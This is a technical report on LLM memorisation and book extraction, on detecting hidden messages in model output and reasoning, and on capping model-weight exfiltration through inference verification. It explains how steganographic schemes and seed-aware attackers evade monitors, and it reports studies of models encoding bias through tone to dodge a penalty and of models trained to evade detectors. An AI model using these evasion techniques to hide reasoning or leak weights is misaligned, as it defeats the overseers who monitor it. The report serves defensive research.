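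The adversarial compression ratio (ACR) of a text is its length divided by the length of the shortest prompt that makes the model output it. The model must produce the text while always picking its most probable next token. If the shortest prompt that elicits a 30-token quotation has 5 tokens, the ACR is 6. This is the inverse of the usual compression ratio, so a high value means the model compresses the text well. Schwarzschild and colleagues count a text from the training data as memorised if its ACR is above 1. This threshold excludes cases where the prompt contains the whole text and asks the model to repeat it.

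The definition resembles Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that makes a given computer output a string. Here the model replaces the computer and the prompt replaces the program. Morris and colleagues draw this connection explicitly and list prompt search as one way to approximate Kolmogorov complexity, which no algorithm can compute exactly.

Nobody can try every possible prompt, so Schwarzschild and colleagues use GCG, the automated search used to find many adversarial suffixes. When the search succeeds, it tries again with a shorter prompt, and when it fails, it tries a longer one. Finding a short prompt proves that the text is compressible, but the search can miss shorter prompts, so the result is only a lower bound on the ACR. Simple random search found somewhat longer prompts than GCG, though the overall pattern was the same. The search can take from a few minutes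 to about ten hours for a single text.

Another drawback of counting tokens is that a prompt of arbitrary tokens can carry far more information per token than ordinary prose. With Pythia's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, five arbitrary tokens can carry 78 bits. If prose takes 4 bits per token, that is enough in principle to specify about 20 tokens that the model has never seen. The control tests are therefore important. For a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters, the search never found a prompt shorter than the target for random strings or for sentences from news articles published after training. By contrast, 47% of a set of famous quotations had an ACR above 1, but only 11% did after the researchers paraphrased them.

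The measure is most useful for checking claims that a model has unlearned something. Schwarzschild and colleagues tested three such cases:

- They told a chat model not to give famous quotations. It then refused ordinary requests, but short prompts could still elicit the quotations.
- They fine-tuned a model on questions and answers about invented authors, then trained it to forget some of them. After 16 steps it could no longer give any of those answers exactly, although a considerable share still had an ACR above 1.
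- They examined a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. Nearly as much of the Harry Potter text was compressible as before. The model also still gave correct answers a lower surprisal than wrong ones, and could answer questions about the books in Russian.

Schwarzschild and colleagues prefer ACR to perplexity for legal disputes partly because it is harder to manipulate. A developer could rescale a model's probabilities to raise the perplexity of a text without changing which token is most probable. The right threshold for ACR is debatable. If a text counts as memorised only when the model compresses it better than SMAZ, a compressor designed for short strings, far fewer texts qualify. ACR can also be high without memorisation, as when a short instruction to count from 1 to 1,000 produces a very long output.

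### Extracting books, and what courts made of it

Extraction is more direct evidence of memorisation, and it is closely related to surprisal. The survey *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (Satvaty, Verberne and Turkmen, 2024) describes the usual test, which gives the model 50 tokens from a document and checks whether it continues with the next 50. If the model does so half the time, the continuation's total surprisal is 1 bit. At 4 bits per token, 50 tokens of unfamiliar prose would total 200 bits, so the model would have a 2⁻²⁰⁰ chance of producing them exactly. The gap is large, so a rough estimate of the text's predictability without memorisation is enough. Membership inference needs a precise baseline because it has to detect a difference of only a few bits.

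Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) used these probabilities in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. Most of the models they tested hadn't memorised most of the books. But the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 had memorised 42% of the first Harry Potter book well enough to reproduce 50-token excerpts at least half the time. For Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*, the share was 0.13%.

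*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) recovered about 96% of the first Harry Potter book, nearly word for word, from a jailbroken Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but only 4% from GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 eventually refused to continue, so the low figure doesn't show that it had memorised less.

Kadrey and other authors sued Meta for training Llama on their books. In June 2025 a federal judge in California ruled for Meta. Among other arguments, the authors had claimed that Llama could reproduce their work. The judge rejected this because even prompts designed to extract training data had produced no more than 50 words from any of their books.

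A court in Munich reached a different result in November 2025, in a lawsuit by GEMA, a German music rights society, against OpenAI. ChatGPT had reproduced much of the lyrics of nine German songs in response to simple prompts. The court decided that the lyrics were too long and complex for this to be a coincidence, and held that storing them in the model was itself a form of copying under copyright law. Surprisal can be used to make the same argument, that a model which hadn't memorised the lyrics would have been extremely unlikely to produce them, but the judges didn't calculate it.

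## Can they detect hidden messages in a model's text?

A statistic can detect a hidden message only if hiding it changed how probable the text is. Overseers of AI systems read what models write, including the reasoning a model produces before it answers (its chain of thought) and the messages AI agents send each other. Steganography, which hides messages in ordinary-looking text, would make this reading much less useful. Statistics that ignore a text's meaning can catch crude attempts, but a well-built scheme produces no change for them to detect. Detection is even harder in a model's own reasoning, because nobody knows what that reasoning would look like without hidden messages.

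### How detectable is a hidden message?

In 1984 the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons described two prisoners who plan an escape by letter. A warden reads everything they write and will separate them at the first sign of a hidden message. Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treats the warden's task as deciding whether a letter comes from the distribution of ordinary letters, p₀, or the distribution of letters that carry a hidden message, p₁. The warden knows both distributions and how the scheme works, but not the prisoners' secret key. Cachin measures the scheme's security by the KL divergence D(p₀‖p₁). The smaller the divergence, the harder the messages are to detect.

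Suppose the warden must never accuse an innocent prisoner, so her false positive rate is 0, and she misses a share β of the letters that carry messages. Her rule sorts letters into two piles, flagged and unflagged. An ordinary letter always lands in the unflagged pile, while one with a message lands there with probability β. If we look only at which pile a letter lands in, the KL divergence is

1 × log₂(1 / β) = −log₂ β

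Sorting letters into piles throws information away, which can't increase the KL divergence. Therefore −log₂ β is at most D, and

β ≥ 2^(−D)

If D is 1 bit, a warden who never raises a false alarm misses at least half of the messages. At 3 bits she misses at least an eighth, and at 0.1 bits at least 93%. Tolerating a few false alarms doesn't help much when D is small. Cachin's more general bound implies that at 0.1 bits, a warden with a 1% false positive rate still catches fewer than 10% of the messages.

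These limits apply even to the best possible detector, but D covers everything the warden sees. At 0.1 bits per letter, 100 independent letters add up to 10 bits, which lowers the bound to about one in a thousand. Unless D is exactly zero, a hidden channel becomes easier to detect as its users send more letters.

Cachin also lets both distributions depend on circumstances known to everyone, such as the news or the weather. The equivalent for a chatbot is the prompt. A paragraph about sailing may be normal English but a very improbable answer to a question about tax.

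### When concealment can be perfect

If p₀ and p₁ are identical, D is zero and reading the letters doesn't help the warden detect hidden messages. Cachin proves that schemes with D = 0 exist. In his simplest example, the prisoners normally send each other random bits, and an encrypted message looks exactly like random bits. He admits that no warden would allow such letters. The theorem applies to real letters only to the extent that its description of ordinary text is accurate.

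Perfect concealment has become a practical concern because anyone who can run a language model can compute the exact distribution of its output, which nobody can do for human prose. A perfectly concealed message would pass every test in this report that uses only the text, including the comparison of average surprisal with the model's entropy.

Perfect schemes usually also assume a secret key. *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) proves that a key isn't always necessary when each letter in the source depends only on a fixed number of earlier letters. But the hidden bits must already look random, and a meaningful message looks random only after encryption, which normally requires a key. Rippin, Marshall and colleagues (2026) found in *Tool Use Enables Undetectable Steganography in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* that AI agents with ordinary tools can already build undetectable schemes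 when asked, and that the main remaining obstacle is getting two agents to settle on the same scheme and key without discussing it.

The 2008 paper shows that the number of bits a perfect scheme can hide per letter can approach the entropy of the text but not exceed it. If a model gives one token a probability of 0.99, that token must appear 99 times out of 100 whatever the message is, or the distribution would change. If the remaining 0.01 belongs to a single alternative, the entropy is 0.08 bits, and a thousand such tokens could hide about 80 bits, or ten characters. If the model instead had 16 equally likely choices each time, a thousand tokens could hide 4,000 bits. A story can therefore hide far more than a form letter or routine code.

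Schemes that ignore this limit leave traces. *LLMs Can Hide Text in Other Text of the Same Length* (Norelli and Bronstein, 2025) found that texts carrying hidden messages were less probable than the originals. Most of the difference came from places where the model was almost certain of the next token but the text contained a different one. An overseer could look for these places by comparing each token's surprisal with the entropy at its position, as Min-K%++ does to detect training data.

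### Ciphers are easier to notice

If a model wrote its reasoning in a cipher, the high perplexity would probably alert an overseer that the text had a hidden meaning, though she might not be able to read it. The more important question is whether a model can reason well in a cipher at all.

In *All Code, No Thought* (ICLR 2026), Guo, Sleight and Roger prompted and fine-tuned up to ten models to solve mathematics problems while reasoning in each of 28 ciphers. Accuracy often fell considerably, even when a model could translate the same cipher into English. The strongest models reasoned well in famous ciphers such as Rot13, a simple letter substitution, but struggled with obscure ones. Models reasoned better in ciphers that were more common in their pretraining data, and additional fine-tuning improved this ability only slowly.

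This is fairly good news for overseers, because a cipher common enough for a model to think in is usually one that a monitor can also decode. But the models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be better at thinking in ciphers.

Private codewords fall between ciphers and true steganography. A model that writes "sun" whenever it means "heads" produces readable English with slightly odd word choices. The text's gzip compression ratio would hardly change, and perplexity would rise only at those words.

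### How detectors do on real schemes

*A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (2026) covers 148 ways of hiding messages in text and 60 ways of detecting them. Many detectors are classifiers trained on text with and without hidden messages. *STEGOGUARD-LM* (2026) warns that their accuracy depends on the encodings in their training data. It also warns that a good detector of machine-written text may not find hidden messages. Such a detector distinguishes machine text from human text, but texts with and without a hidden message may both come from the same model.

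According to the survey, a scheme that makes each text look natural to a reader can make its texts statistically unnatural as a group. This conflict also affects perplexity filters. If the scheme always chose very likely words, for example, every text would read smoothly but the average surprisal would be too low. An overseer looking for hidden messages should therefore be suspicious of unusually low perplexity as well as unusually high perplexity.

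Detectors do about as badly as the theorem predicts against a scheme designed to match the model's distribution exactly. In *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding*, Yan and Murawaki (2026) trained classifiers to recognise such a scheme's output, basing them on BERT and RoBERTa, language models often used for such tasks. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The classifiers were right between 47.8% and 50.6% of the time on text from GPT-2, OPT-1.3B and Llama 2, and people scored between 46.6% and 50.6%.

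Proofs of perfect security assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. Cao, Wang and Hu (2026) exploit this flaw, which they call "low-probability vanishing", in *Breaking the "Provable Security"*. Suppose that rounding keeps the rarest tokens out of text with a hidden message, and that in ordinary text these tokens together have a probability of 0.001 at each position. Ordinary text of 5,000 tokens would have a 0.7% chance of containing none of them, so their absence would multiply the odds of a hidden message by about 150. If their combined probability were one in a million, the overseer would need about five million tokens for the same evidence.

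Rounding also causes problems for the sender and receiver. *STEALTH* (2026) explains that they often need identical probabilities, down to the last bit, which is hard to achieve in practice. Two copies of the same model can compute slightly different probabilities, and storing one copy at lower precision makes the differences larger and more systematic.

Even someone who knows the message may fail to find it in the text. In *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026) told three smaller commercial models (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash) to hide short messages in 7,200 texts. When given their own texts to decode, the models recovered 4,821 of the messages. In 946 of these cases, the researchers could not locate the encoding, even though they had both the message and the instructions. In another 706 texts, including some whose messages the models had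 failed to recover, the researchers found the message in patterns that the instructions had not specified. They checked these patterns against 1,500 texts paired with unrelated messages and got no matches, so coincidence is unlikely.

The receiver may have guessed some of the 946 correctly. When Tailor and colleagues changed a single character of the hidden message, Gemini still returned the original phrase in 44 of 58 cases, apparently because the original made more sense. Even so, a classifier trained on known encodings would struggle with models that choose patterns nobody has listed.

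*Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* (Westphal, Navaie and Rosas, 2026) proposes reading a model's internal activations to detect whether it has been fine-tuned to leak secrets from its prompts. Fine-tuning changes the statistics of a model's text even if it teaches no hidden code, so a change in those statistics doesn't by itself show that the model has learned one. In a follow-up, *Now You (Still) See Me* (2026), Westphal, Douglas and colleagues found that training can make a model evade such a detector while its secrets remain recoverable. They restored detection for all five of their evasive models by testing them on texts that left less freedom for hiding.

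### Reasoning has no clean reference sample

All the text-based methods above compare a suspicious text with ordinary text. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues argue in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026) that this is circular for a model's reasoning, because an overseer would need to know which reasoning contains hidden messages before they could collect a sample without them.

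Another model's reasoning is hard to use as a baseline, because what counts as normal differs a lot between models and training methods. Odd language is also an unreliable sign of a hidden message, since it can be left over from training and reasoning with a well-hidden message would look normal. For example, OpenAI's o3 has produced reasoning with peculiar word choices, and Anwar and colleagues say it is unclear whether these are harmless or an attempt at encoded reasoning.

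This limits content-blind statistics more severely than Cachin's bound does. The bound assumes a warden who knows p₀. An overseer of a model's reasoning can compute the model's own probabilities, but if the model has learned to put hidden messages in its reasoning, those probabilities already reflect that, and the reasoning will look ordinary when measured against them.

### Measuring who benefits from a text

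Anwar and colleagues propose looking at how much a text helps different readers. A hidden message should help a reader who can decode it (the "receiver") more than one who can't (the "sentinel", a trusted model of similar ability). When the concern is a model's reasoning, the receiver is the model itself.

To compare the two, they define a quantity called generalised V-information. Let X be a question, Y the correct answer, Z the suspicious text, and V a class of readers with certain abilities. The auditor chooses a scoring rule u, for instance 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Then

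U(Y | X) = the highest expected score that a reader in V can achieve from X alone

U(Y | X, Z) = the highest expected score that a reader in V can achieve from X and Z

I(Z → Y | X) = U(Y | X, Z) − U(Y | X)

This measure depends on who is reading, unlike Shannon's information. Encrypting a text may preserve all of its Shannon information, yet leave a reader without the key unable to use any of it. An earlier version of the measure, called V-information, always scored readers by the log-probability they gave to the right answer. Anwar and colleagues allow any score, partly because probabilities from different language models are hard to compare.

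The steganographic gap is the difference between what the two readers gain:

gap = I(receiver) − I(sentinel)

normalised gap = 1 − I(sentinel) / I(receiver)

A normalised gap of 0 means that the text helps both equally, and 1 means that it helps only the receiver.

In one experiment, models were trained to track a series of coin flips using codewords. The first model used one codeword for heads and one for tails. The second used two for each, including the first model's, and the third used none. Each model (the receiver) then read reasoning written by itself or by another model. The receiver's gain in the table is the increase in its share of correct answers.

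| Receiver | Sentinel | Receiver's gain | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four codewords | No codewords | 0.52 | 0.92 |
| Four codewords | Two codewords | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| Two codewords | No codewords | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| No codewords | No codewords | 0.35 | 0.01 |

In the second and third rows the sentinel is missing two codewords, but the gaps are very different, so counting unknown words would be a poor substitute for the test. Giving a sentinel more time to think narrowed the gap, because it began to work out what the codewords meant.

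In two further experiments, the researchers used ciphers. As they enciphered more of the words in a piece of reasoning, the normalised gap rose smoothly from 0 to 1. They also fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 2,000 to 6,000 examples of enciphered reasoning about programs with a backdoor, and asked each reader to find the secret input that triggered the backdoor. More fine-tuning widened the gap for every sentinel. Sentinels based on GPT-4.1 had smaller gaps than those based on the newer GPT-5, possibly because they shared tendencies with the model they were auditing.

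These experiments show that the gap responds to unreadable text, but perplexity would also have flagged the ciphers. Anwar and colleagues did not test the gap on a perfectly secure scheme, though in principle it should work there because it doesn't depend on the text looking unusual. They suggest screening first with statistics that take little compute, then using the gap for closer investigation.

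A sentinel that is less capable than the receiver can create a gap even when nothing is hidden, so the auditor should try several sentinels. The auditor must also ask the right question. In one test, a cipher left the numbers in mathematical reasoning readable. The gap was near zero when the auditor asked for the answer to the problem, but large when the auditor asked whether the model had remarked that it was being evaluated. The test can also miss a message that affects behaviour only later, or a model that deliberately performs badly during the audit.

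### Do models hide messages without being asked?

Training can produce hidden signalling that nobody asked for. According to *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (2026), Mathew and colleagues showed that it can emerge from badly specified rewards, which in their experiments made hidden communication useful.

Anwar and colleagues trained a model to summarise loan applications and then decide on them from the summaries alone. In the training data, English applicants were always rejected and Welsh ones always accepted, and the model lost reward if its summary mentioned nationality. It learned to describe English applicants in a negative tone. Its decisions were about 90% accurate, while the legitimate rule, based on income and expenses, would have reached 70%.

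The trained and untrained versions of the model were both 88% accurate from the same summaries, so there was no positive gap. By Anwar and colleagues' definition this isn't steganography, because any capable model can pick up the tone. But an auditor who relied only on the gap would have passed a model that discriminates by nationality. In an earlier study with a similar task, Farquhar and colleagues found that much longer training replaced the tone with a private code.

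There is little evidence on deployed models. As of April 2026, Anwar and colleagues knew of only one leading developer, Anthropic, that had published tests for encoded reasoning. Anthropic collects reasoning from a trained model and has another model paraphrase it. It then fine-tunes one copy of the original base model on the reasoning and another on the paraphrases. If the copy trained on the paraphrases does worse, the original wording may have contained useful information that the paraphrasing removed.

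Anwar and colleagues think either result is hard to interpret. A paraphraser can drop a legitimate step of the argument, creating a difference even when nothing was hidden. If there is no difference, the code may have survived paraphrasing, or the base model may have failed to learn it from the examples. So there is no clear case of a deployed model hiding messages unprompted, but the tests couldn't rule it out.

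### Rewriting the text instead

An overseer who can't detect a hidden message may still be able to destroy it by having a trusted model paraphrase the text before anyone acts on it. Paraphrasing keeps the meaning but loses most of the choices between equivalent wordings, which can carry the message. This works without a reference sample, and it may work even against a perfectly secure scheme, because the scheme may depend on the exact words.

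*Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning* (Roger and Greenblatt, 2023) found that, under the right conditions, paraphrasing prevented even the best encoding schemes it tested from carrying more than 3 bits per kilobyte of text. Without paraphrasing, a kilobyte of English (roughly 230 tokens) could hide up to about 460 bits at an entropy of 2 bits per token. Three bits are only enough to choose one of eight options, but 50 kilobytes at that rate could still carry a 128-bit encryption key.

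Paraphrasing offers less protection when the text's meaning or tone carries the message. A faithful paraphrase of the loan summaries would keep their negative tone and pass on the bias. Mathew and colleagues found that the signalling in their experiments could survive paraphrasing, and other researchers have designed schemes to withstand it.

Anwar and colleagues tried to make paraphrasing more reliable by training a small model to minimise the steganographic gap. The model lost reward if its paraphrase changed the receiver's answer, so it had to put the hidden content in plain language rather than delete it. It nearly eliminated the gap on the coin-flip task, while a paraphraser trained without the gap in its reward did not. The method needs a receiver that already knows the code, and the researchers tried it only on a handful of codewords.

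Rewriting every message takes computation and can damage text that contained nothing hidden. *STEGOGUARD-LM* considers using a detector to decide which messages to rewrite. This reduces the number of rewrites, but any hidden message the detector misses is left intact. Against a perfectly secure scheme, the operator would have to rewrite everything or choose what to rewrite by how much harm a leak could do.

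## Can they limit how much secret data leaves in a model's output?

An operator who can't tell whether a text contains a hidden message may still be able to limit how many bits it could hide. A low limit protects well when the secret is very large. The main example is a model's weights, the billions of numbers it learned in training, which let anyone who has them run a copy of the model. An attacker who controls the server that runs the model could hide pieces of the weights in ordinary replies, and an accomplice posing as a customer could collect them. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) proposes a way to cap the speed of such a leak.

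Suppose the weights take up one terabyte, or 8 × 10¹² bits, and the server writes a billion tokens a day. With one hidden bit per token, the leak takes

8 × 10¹² / 10⁹ = 8,000 days

or about 22 years. A cap of 0.01 bits per token makes it 800,000 days. A service with a thousand times the traffic would leak the weights in 8 days at the first rate and 800 at the second.

A perplexity filter can't enforce such a cap. It would catch weights sent as long strings of digits, but a perfectly concealed message can use all the entropy of normal text without changing the text's average surprisal. The operator therefore needs to reduce the entropy itself. They can do this without changing the text by recording the random numbers the server used to generate it.

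### Recomputing the reply

A language model's "random" choices come from a generator that turns a starting number, the seed, into a fixed sequence. Anyone with the same model, prompt and seed can therefore work out which token the server should have chosen at each position. They can then detect a wrong token even if it had a probability of 0.3 and would look unremarkable to someone without the seed.

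The method, called inference verification, has four steps:

1. A trusted system logs every prompt and reply, together with the seed and the model version.
2. A separate verification server picks logged replies at random and runs each one through a trusted copy of the model. This takes much less computing time than writing the reply did, because the model can score all positions in parallel.
3. The verification server regenerates the random numbers from the seed and works out the correct token at each position.
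4. It scores how plausible the token in the reply is under honest computation, and flags tokens that score too low.

Many servers choose tokens with the Gumbel-max method. The model gives each possible token a raw score, called a logit. The server adds random noise, and the token with the highest total wins:

total = logit + T × noise

Here T is the temperature, which controls how random the output is. The seed determines the noise, so the verifier can reproduce it.

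Exact matching doesn't work because computers round numbers, so the order of addition can change the result. If a computer rounds every result to three significant digits, (1000 + 4) + 4 equals 1000, but 1000 + (4 + 4) equals 1010. The order in which a graphics processor (GPU) adds numbers depends partly on how many other requests it is handling at the time. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which 1,000 runs of one prompt, with random sampling turned off, gave 80 different replies.

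One changed token also affects every token after it, so the verifier predicts each token from the text the server actually sent instead of writing its own reply. Karvonen and colleagues found that over 98% of tokens then match. Where a token differs, there are usually only two or three alternatives.

The score has to separate these harmless mismatches from deliberate ones. Suppose the correct token has a total of 5.30 and the runner-up has 5.25, and rounding shifts each total by a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The chance that the runner-up overtakes the correct token is

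Φ(−0.05 / (0.1 × √2)) = 36%

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a token with a total of 4.30, the chance is less than one in a trillion. The verifier would accept the runner-up and flag the other token, although both might look ordinary to a perplexity filter.

### From accepted tokens to a limit on bits

If the verifier accepts only one token at some position, the attacker can't hide anything there. If it accepts two, the choice between them can convey one bit. In general, when Aₜ is the set of tokens that the verifier accepts at position t,

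hidden bits ≤ log₂|A₁| + log₂|A₂| + … + log₂|Aₙ|

If a verifier accepts only one token at 980 positions of a 1,000-token reply and two at each of the other 20, about a million different replies (2²⁰) would pass. Choosing one of them conveys at most 20 bits, or 0.02 bits per token. This limit applies to every method of encoding data, even a perfectly concealed one, because it depends on the number of replies that would pass and not on detecting the hidden data.

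Rinberg and colleagues prove a more general version. Suppose the verifier accepts a reply of n tokens only if its surprisal, given the seed, is at most τ bits per token. Every accepted reply then has a probability of at least 2^(−nτ). Probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so there are at most 2^(nτ) such replies, which can carry at most nτ bits. This holds even if the accomplice knows the seed.

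A second theorem gives a tighter limit if the accomplice doesn't know the seed and the attacker has little time to search for replies with unusually many near-ties. If 2% of positions offer a choice of two tokens, the limit is about 0.02 bits per token. A third theorem makes stronger assumptions and is meant to give an even tighter limit, but its formula, which appears to contain an error, gives 0.86 bits per token for the same values.

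### Measured leak rates

To estimate the limit in practice, Rinberg and colleagues had four open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters write replies of up to 500 tokens to 500 prompts from real conversations. Their score gave about 0.1% of the largest model's honest tokens the worst possible rating, so they added a check on how highly the model had ranked each token before noise was added. A low-scoring token counts as "suspicious" if it ranked among the top eight or so, and "dangerous" otherwise. A choice among eight tokens conveys at most three bits.

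For the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the verifier reduced the possible leak to less than 0.5% of the theoretical maximum, a reported slowdown of more than 200 times in how fast data could leak. However, an attacker could reach that maximum, about 17 bits per token, only by sending completely arbitrary tokens, and even a perplexity filter could catch the resulting gibberish.

A careful attacker is already limited by the entropy of normal text. If that entropy is 1 bit per token, a cap of 0.5% of 17 bits, or about 0.086 bits, slows the leak by a factor of 12. In the terabyte example, the cap raises the time needed from 8,000 days to about 93,000. According to *Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference Verification* (2026), attackers who choose the prompts can also cut the reported slowdown from 200-fold to about 100-fold.

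The false positive rate is unclear because the paper gives it as 1% in one place and 0.01% in another. The rate is per token, so the difference is large over a whole reply. If errors are independent, a 500-token reply has a 5% chance of at least one false flag at the 0.01% rate and a 99% chance at the 1% rate. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) uses the lower figure.

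They consider a data centre whose owner might secretly break an international agreement on AI. Rounding the cap to 0.1 bits per token, they apply it to 200,000 GPUs that each write 2,000 tokens a second:

200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second

At that rate, a terabyte would take 2.3 days to leave. This worst case assumes that every GPU writes text at full speed and every reply carries hidden data. The calculation also shows that a large operator needs a much lower cap per token than a small one.

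The cap could fall almost to zero if the verifier could reproduce the server's rounding errors. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) found that these errors are rarely random. Two runs matched to the last bit when they used the same type of GPU, software, model configuration and number of requests processed together. Some compressed models were exceptions because they used an operation whose order of addition varies from run to run.

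Most of these conditions stay fixed while a server is running, so the only extra thing the operator has to log is the number of requests at each step. Cankaya also wrote a program that reproduces the results of several GPU types on an ordinary processor, so the verifier may not need identical hardware. An attacker who controls how the server groups requests might still be able to influence the rounding slightly.

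### An alarm that can run indefinitely

Where some mismatches remain, false alarms build up. At a false positive rate of 0.01%, a service that generates a billion tokens a day would get 100,000 false flags. Loosening the threshold would help patient attackers, whose replies each look almost normal. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, October 2026) combines evidence from many replies while limiting the chance of ever raising a false alarm.

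The test looks for replies with a mismatch at a position where the correct token led the runner-up by at least a certain margin. A mismatch alone is weak evidence of an attack, because between 41% and 87% of honest replies contained at least one, depending on the model. Honest mismatches mostly happen at near-ties, which the margin is meant to exclude. The researchers use 125 honest replies to estimate an upper limit, q, on how often replies contain a mismatch at or above the margin without an attack.

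The evidence against the server starts at 1. After each reply, the monitor multiplies it by

1 + λ(A − q)

where A is 1 if the reply contains such a mismatch and 0 if it doesn't. The number λ works like the size of a bet. The monitor sets it before seeing the reply, based on how often such mismatches have occurred so far.

With q = 0.1 and λ = 5, a mismatch multiplies the evidence by 5.5, and a reply without one halves it. If the server is honest, the expected factor is at most

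0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1

so the evidence isn't expected to grow. If an attack causes such mismatches in half of all replies, the evidence grows by a typical factor of √(5.5 × 0.5), or 1.66, per reply. It then reaches 200 after about 10 or 11 replies.

The monitor raises the alarm at 200. By Ville's inequality (1939), a quantity that starts at 1, never becomes negative and isn't expected to grow has at most a 0.5% chance of ever reaching 200. The operator can check after every reply and stop at any time without increasing the risk of a false alarm, whereas an ordinary test repeated after every reply would eventually raise a false alarm by chance. Allowing another 0.5% for the possibility that q is too low brings the total risk to at most 1%, however long the monitor runs.

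The monitor runs seven versions with different margins and averages their evidence, since nobody knows in advance which margin will reveal an attack. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested the monitor against attackers who knew the seed and attackers who didn't. Each test used 1,000 streams of 250 replies, drawn repeatedly from the same 250 replies.

| Model | Seed unknown: bits per token | Seed unknown: median replies before alarm | Seed known: highest rate tested, bits per token | Seed known: streams caught |
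|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.10 | 6 | 0.036 | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.18 | 9 | 0.047 | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.16 | 10 | 0.046 | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.12 | 14 | 0.030 | 0% |

The monitor caught every stream from attackers who didn't know the seed and raised no alarms on honest streams. Attackers who know the seed can restrict themselves to near-ties, where their changes look like rounding errors. At lower rates, they sometimes escaped detection on the first two models as well. On Qwen3-32B, for example, the monitor caught all their streams at 0.026 bits per token but only 5.6% at 0.010.

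The two models at the bottom of the table produce more honest mismatches at wide margins, which makes it easier for an attacker to hide data among them. The small calibration set may also have made slow leaks harder to detect. Even if a type of mismatch never appears in 125 honest replies, the formula sets q at 5.6%. With 10,000 replies it would be 0.07%.

For comparison, the researchers tried an alarm that goes off at the first "dangerous" token under the earlier classification. It flagged at least 98% of honest streams but none of the streams from attackers who didn't know the seed, because those attackers chose highly ranked tokens, which count only as suspicious. Rinberg and colleagues had left the alarm rule to the operator, so this tested one simple rule. Still, it shows that their cap depends on the operator also limiting the number of suspicious tokens.

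At the undetected rate of 0.030 bits per token, leaking a terabyte through a billion tokens a day would take more than 700 years. But a 256-bit encryption key would fit into about 17 replies of 500 tokens, and an attacker who had already copied an encrypted backup of the weights would need only that key to read them.

### When the limit fails

The limit on leaks depends on several assumptions about the system around the model.

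| Assumption | What can happen if it is false |
|---|---|
| The verification server runs the correct code | It approves replies that contain stolen data |
| The log matches what was sent | The attacker logs an honest reply and sends a different one |
| The attacker can't predict which replies will be checked | The attacker hides data only in the others |
| The attacker can't choose the seed | A choice among 1,024 seeds conveys up to 10 bits, and every token still matches |
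| The verification server can't leak data | The attacker steals the weights from there, since it also has a copy |
| Replies are the only way out | The attacker uses another route |

Rinberg and colleagues suggest several protections for the verification server, such as keeping it almost entirely offline and letting it send out only its verdicts. The server doesn't have to check every reply. If 1% of replies contain hidden data, a random sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them, though the server still has to recognise it.

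Secret data can also leave through the timing and order of data packets, which Cankaya and colleagues propose to control with a device that releases packets on a set schedule. A dishonest operator could also fake hardware failures and encode information in the point at which each reply breaks off. A cluster of 200,000 GPUs might plausibly have 96 failures a day. At 13 bits each, they would carry about 1,250 bits a day, far too few for the model's weights but enough for several encryption keys.

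The October test also needs a period when the operator knows that the server is clean. If the attack has already begun, the monitor learns to treat it as normal. The guarantee on false alarms can also fail if customers start asking different kinds of questions or the operator changes the software. Verification does not stop someone from training a rival model on honest replies.

### Limiting all outgoing data

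A simpler defence is to limit the total amount of data that can leave the data centre. A 10-gigabyte limit prevents an attacker from stealing more than 10 gigabytes through the connections it covers, even if the attacker controls both the model's server and the verifier. Anthropic already uses such limits. But the limit must leave room for legitimate replies, so the more the operator can compress them, the lower the limit can be.

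*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg et al., April 2026) measured compression ratios of 0.77 for gzip, 0.18 for a general language model and 0.09 for one fine-tuned on the right topic. These ratios are relative to the size of the token IDs, which is smaller than the size of the text, so gzip looks worse here than it usually does. Choosing the fine-tuned model automatically, based on the prompt, gave a ratio of 0.10.

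These ratios give roughly the following limits for a service that writes a billion tokens a day and stores each in two bytes. The last row assumes 500-token replies.

| What leaves the data centre | Bits per day | Days to leak a terabyte |
|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed tokens | 16 billion | 500 |
| Tokens compressed with gzip | 12 billion | 650 |
| Tokens compressed with a general model | 2.9 billion | 2,800 |
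| Tokens compressed with a fine-tuned model | 1.4 billion | 5,600 |
| Ten yes/no answers per reply | 20 million | 400,000 |

These times assume the attacker uses the whole allowance, leaving none for customers. A real attacker would have to go more slowly to avoid being noticed.

Replies can shrink further if rewording is allowed. When Claude Opus 4.5 rewrote its solutions to competition mathematics problems as briefly as possible, the compression ratio fell from 0.073 to 0.039.

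The last row of the table is based on a more drastic method. A small model outside the protected area drafts an answer and generates ten yes/no questions about it. A large model inside replies with ten bits, and the small model revises its draft. The questions don't have to be sent, because the protected side can generate them with an identical copy of the small model.

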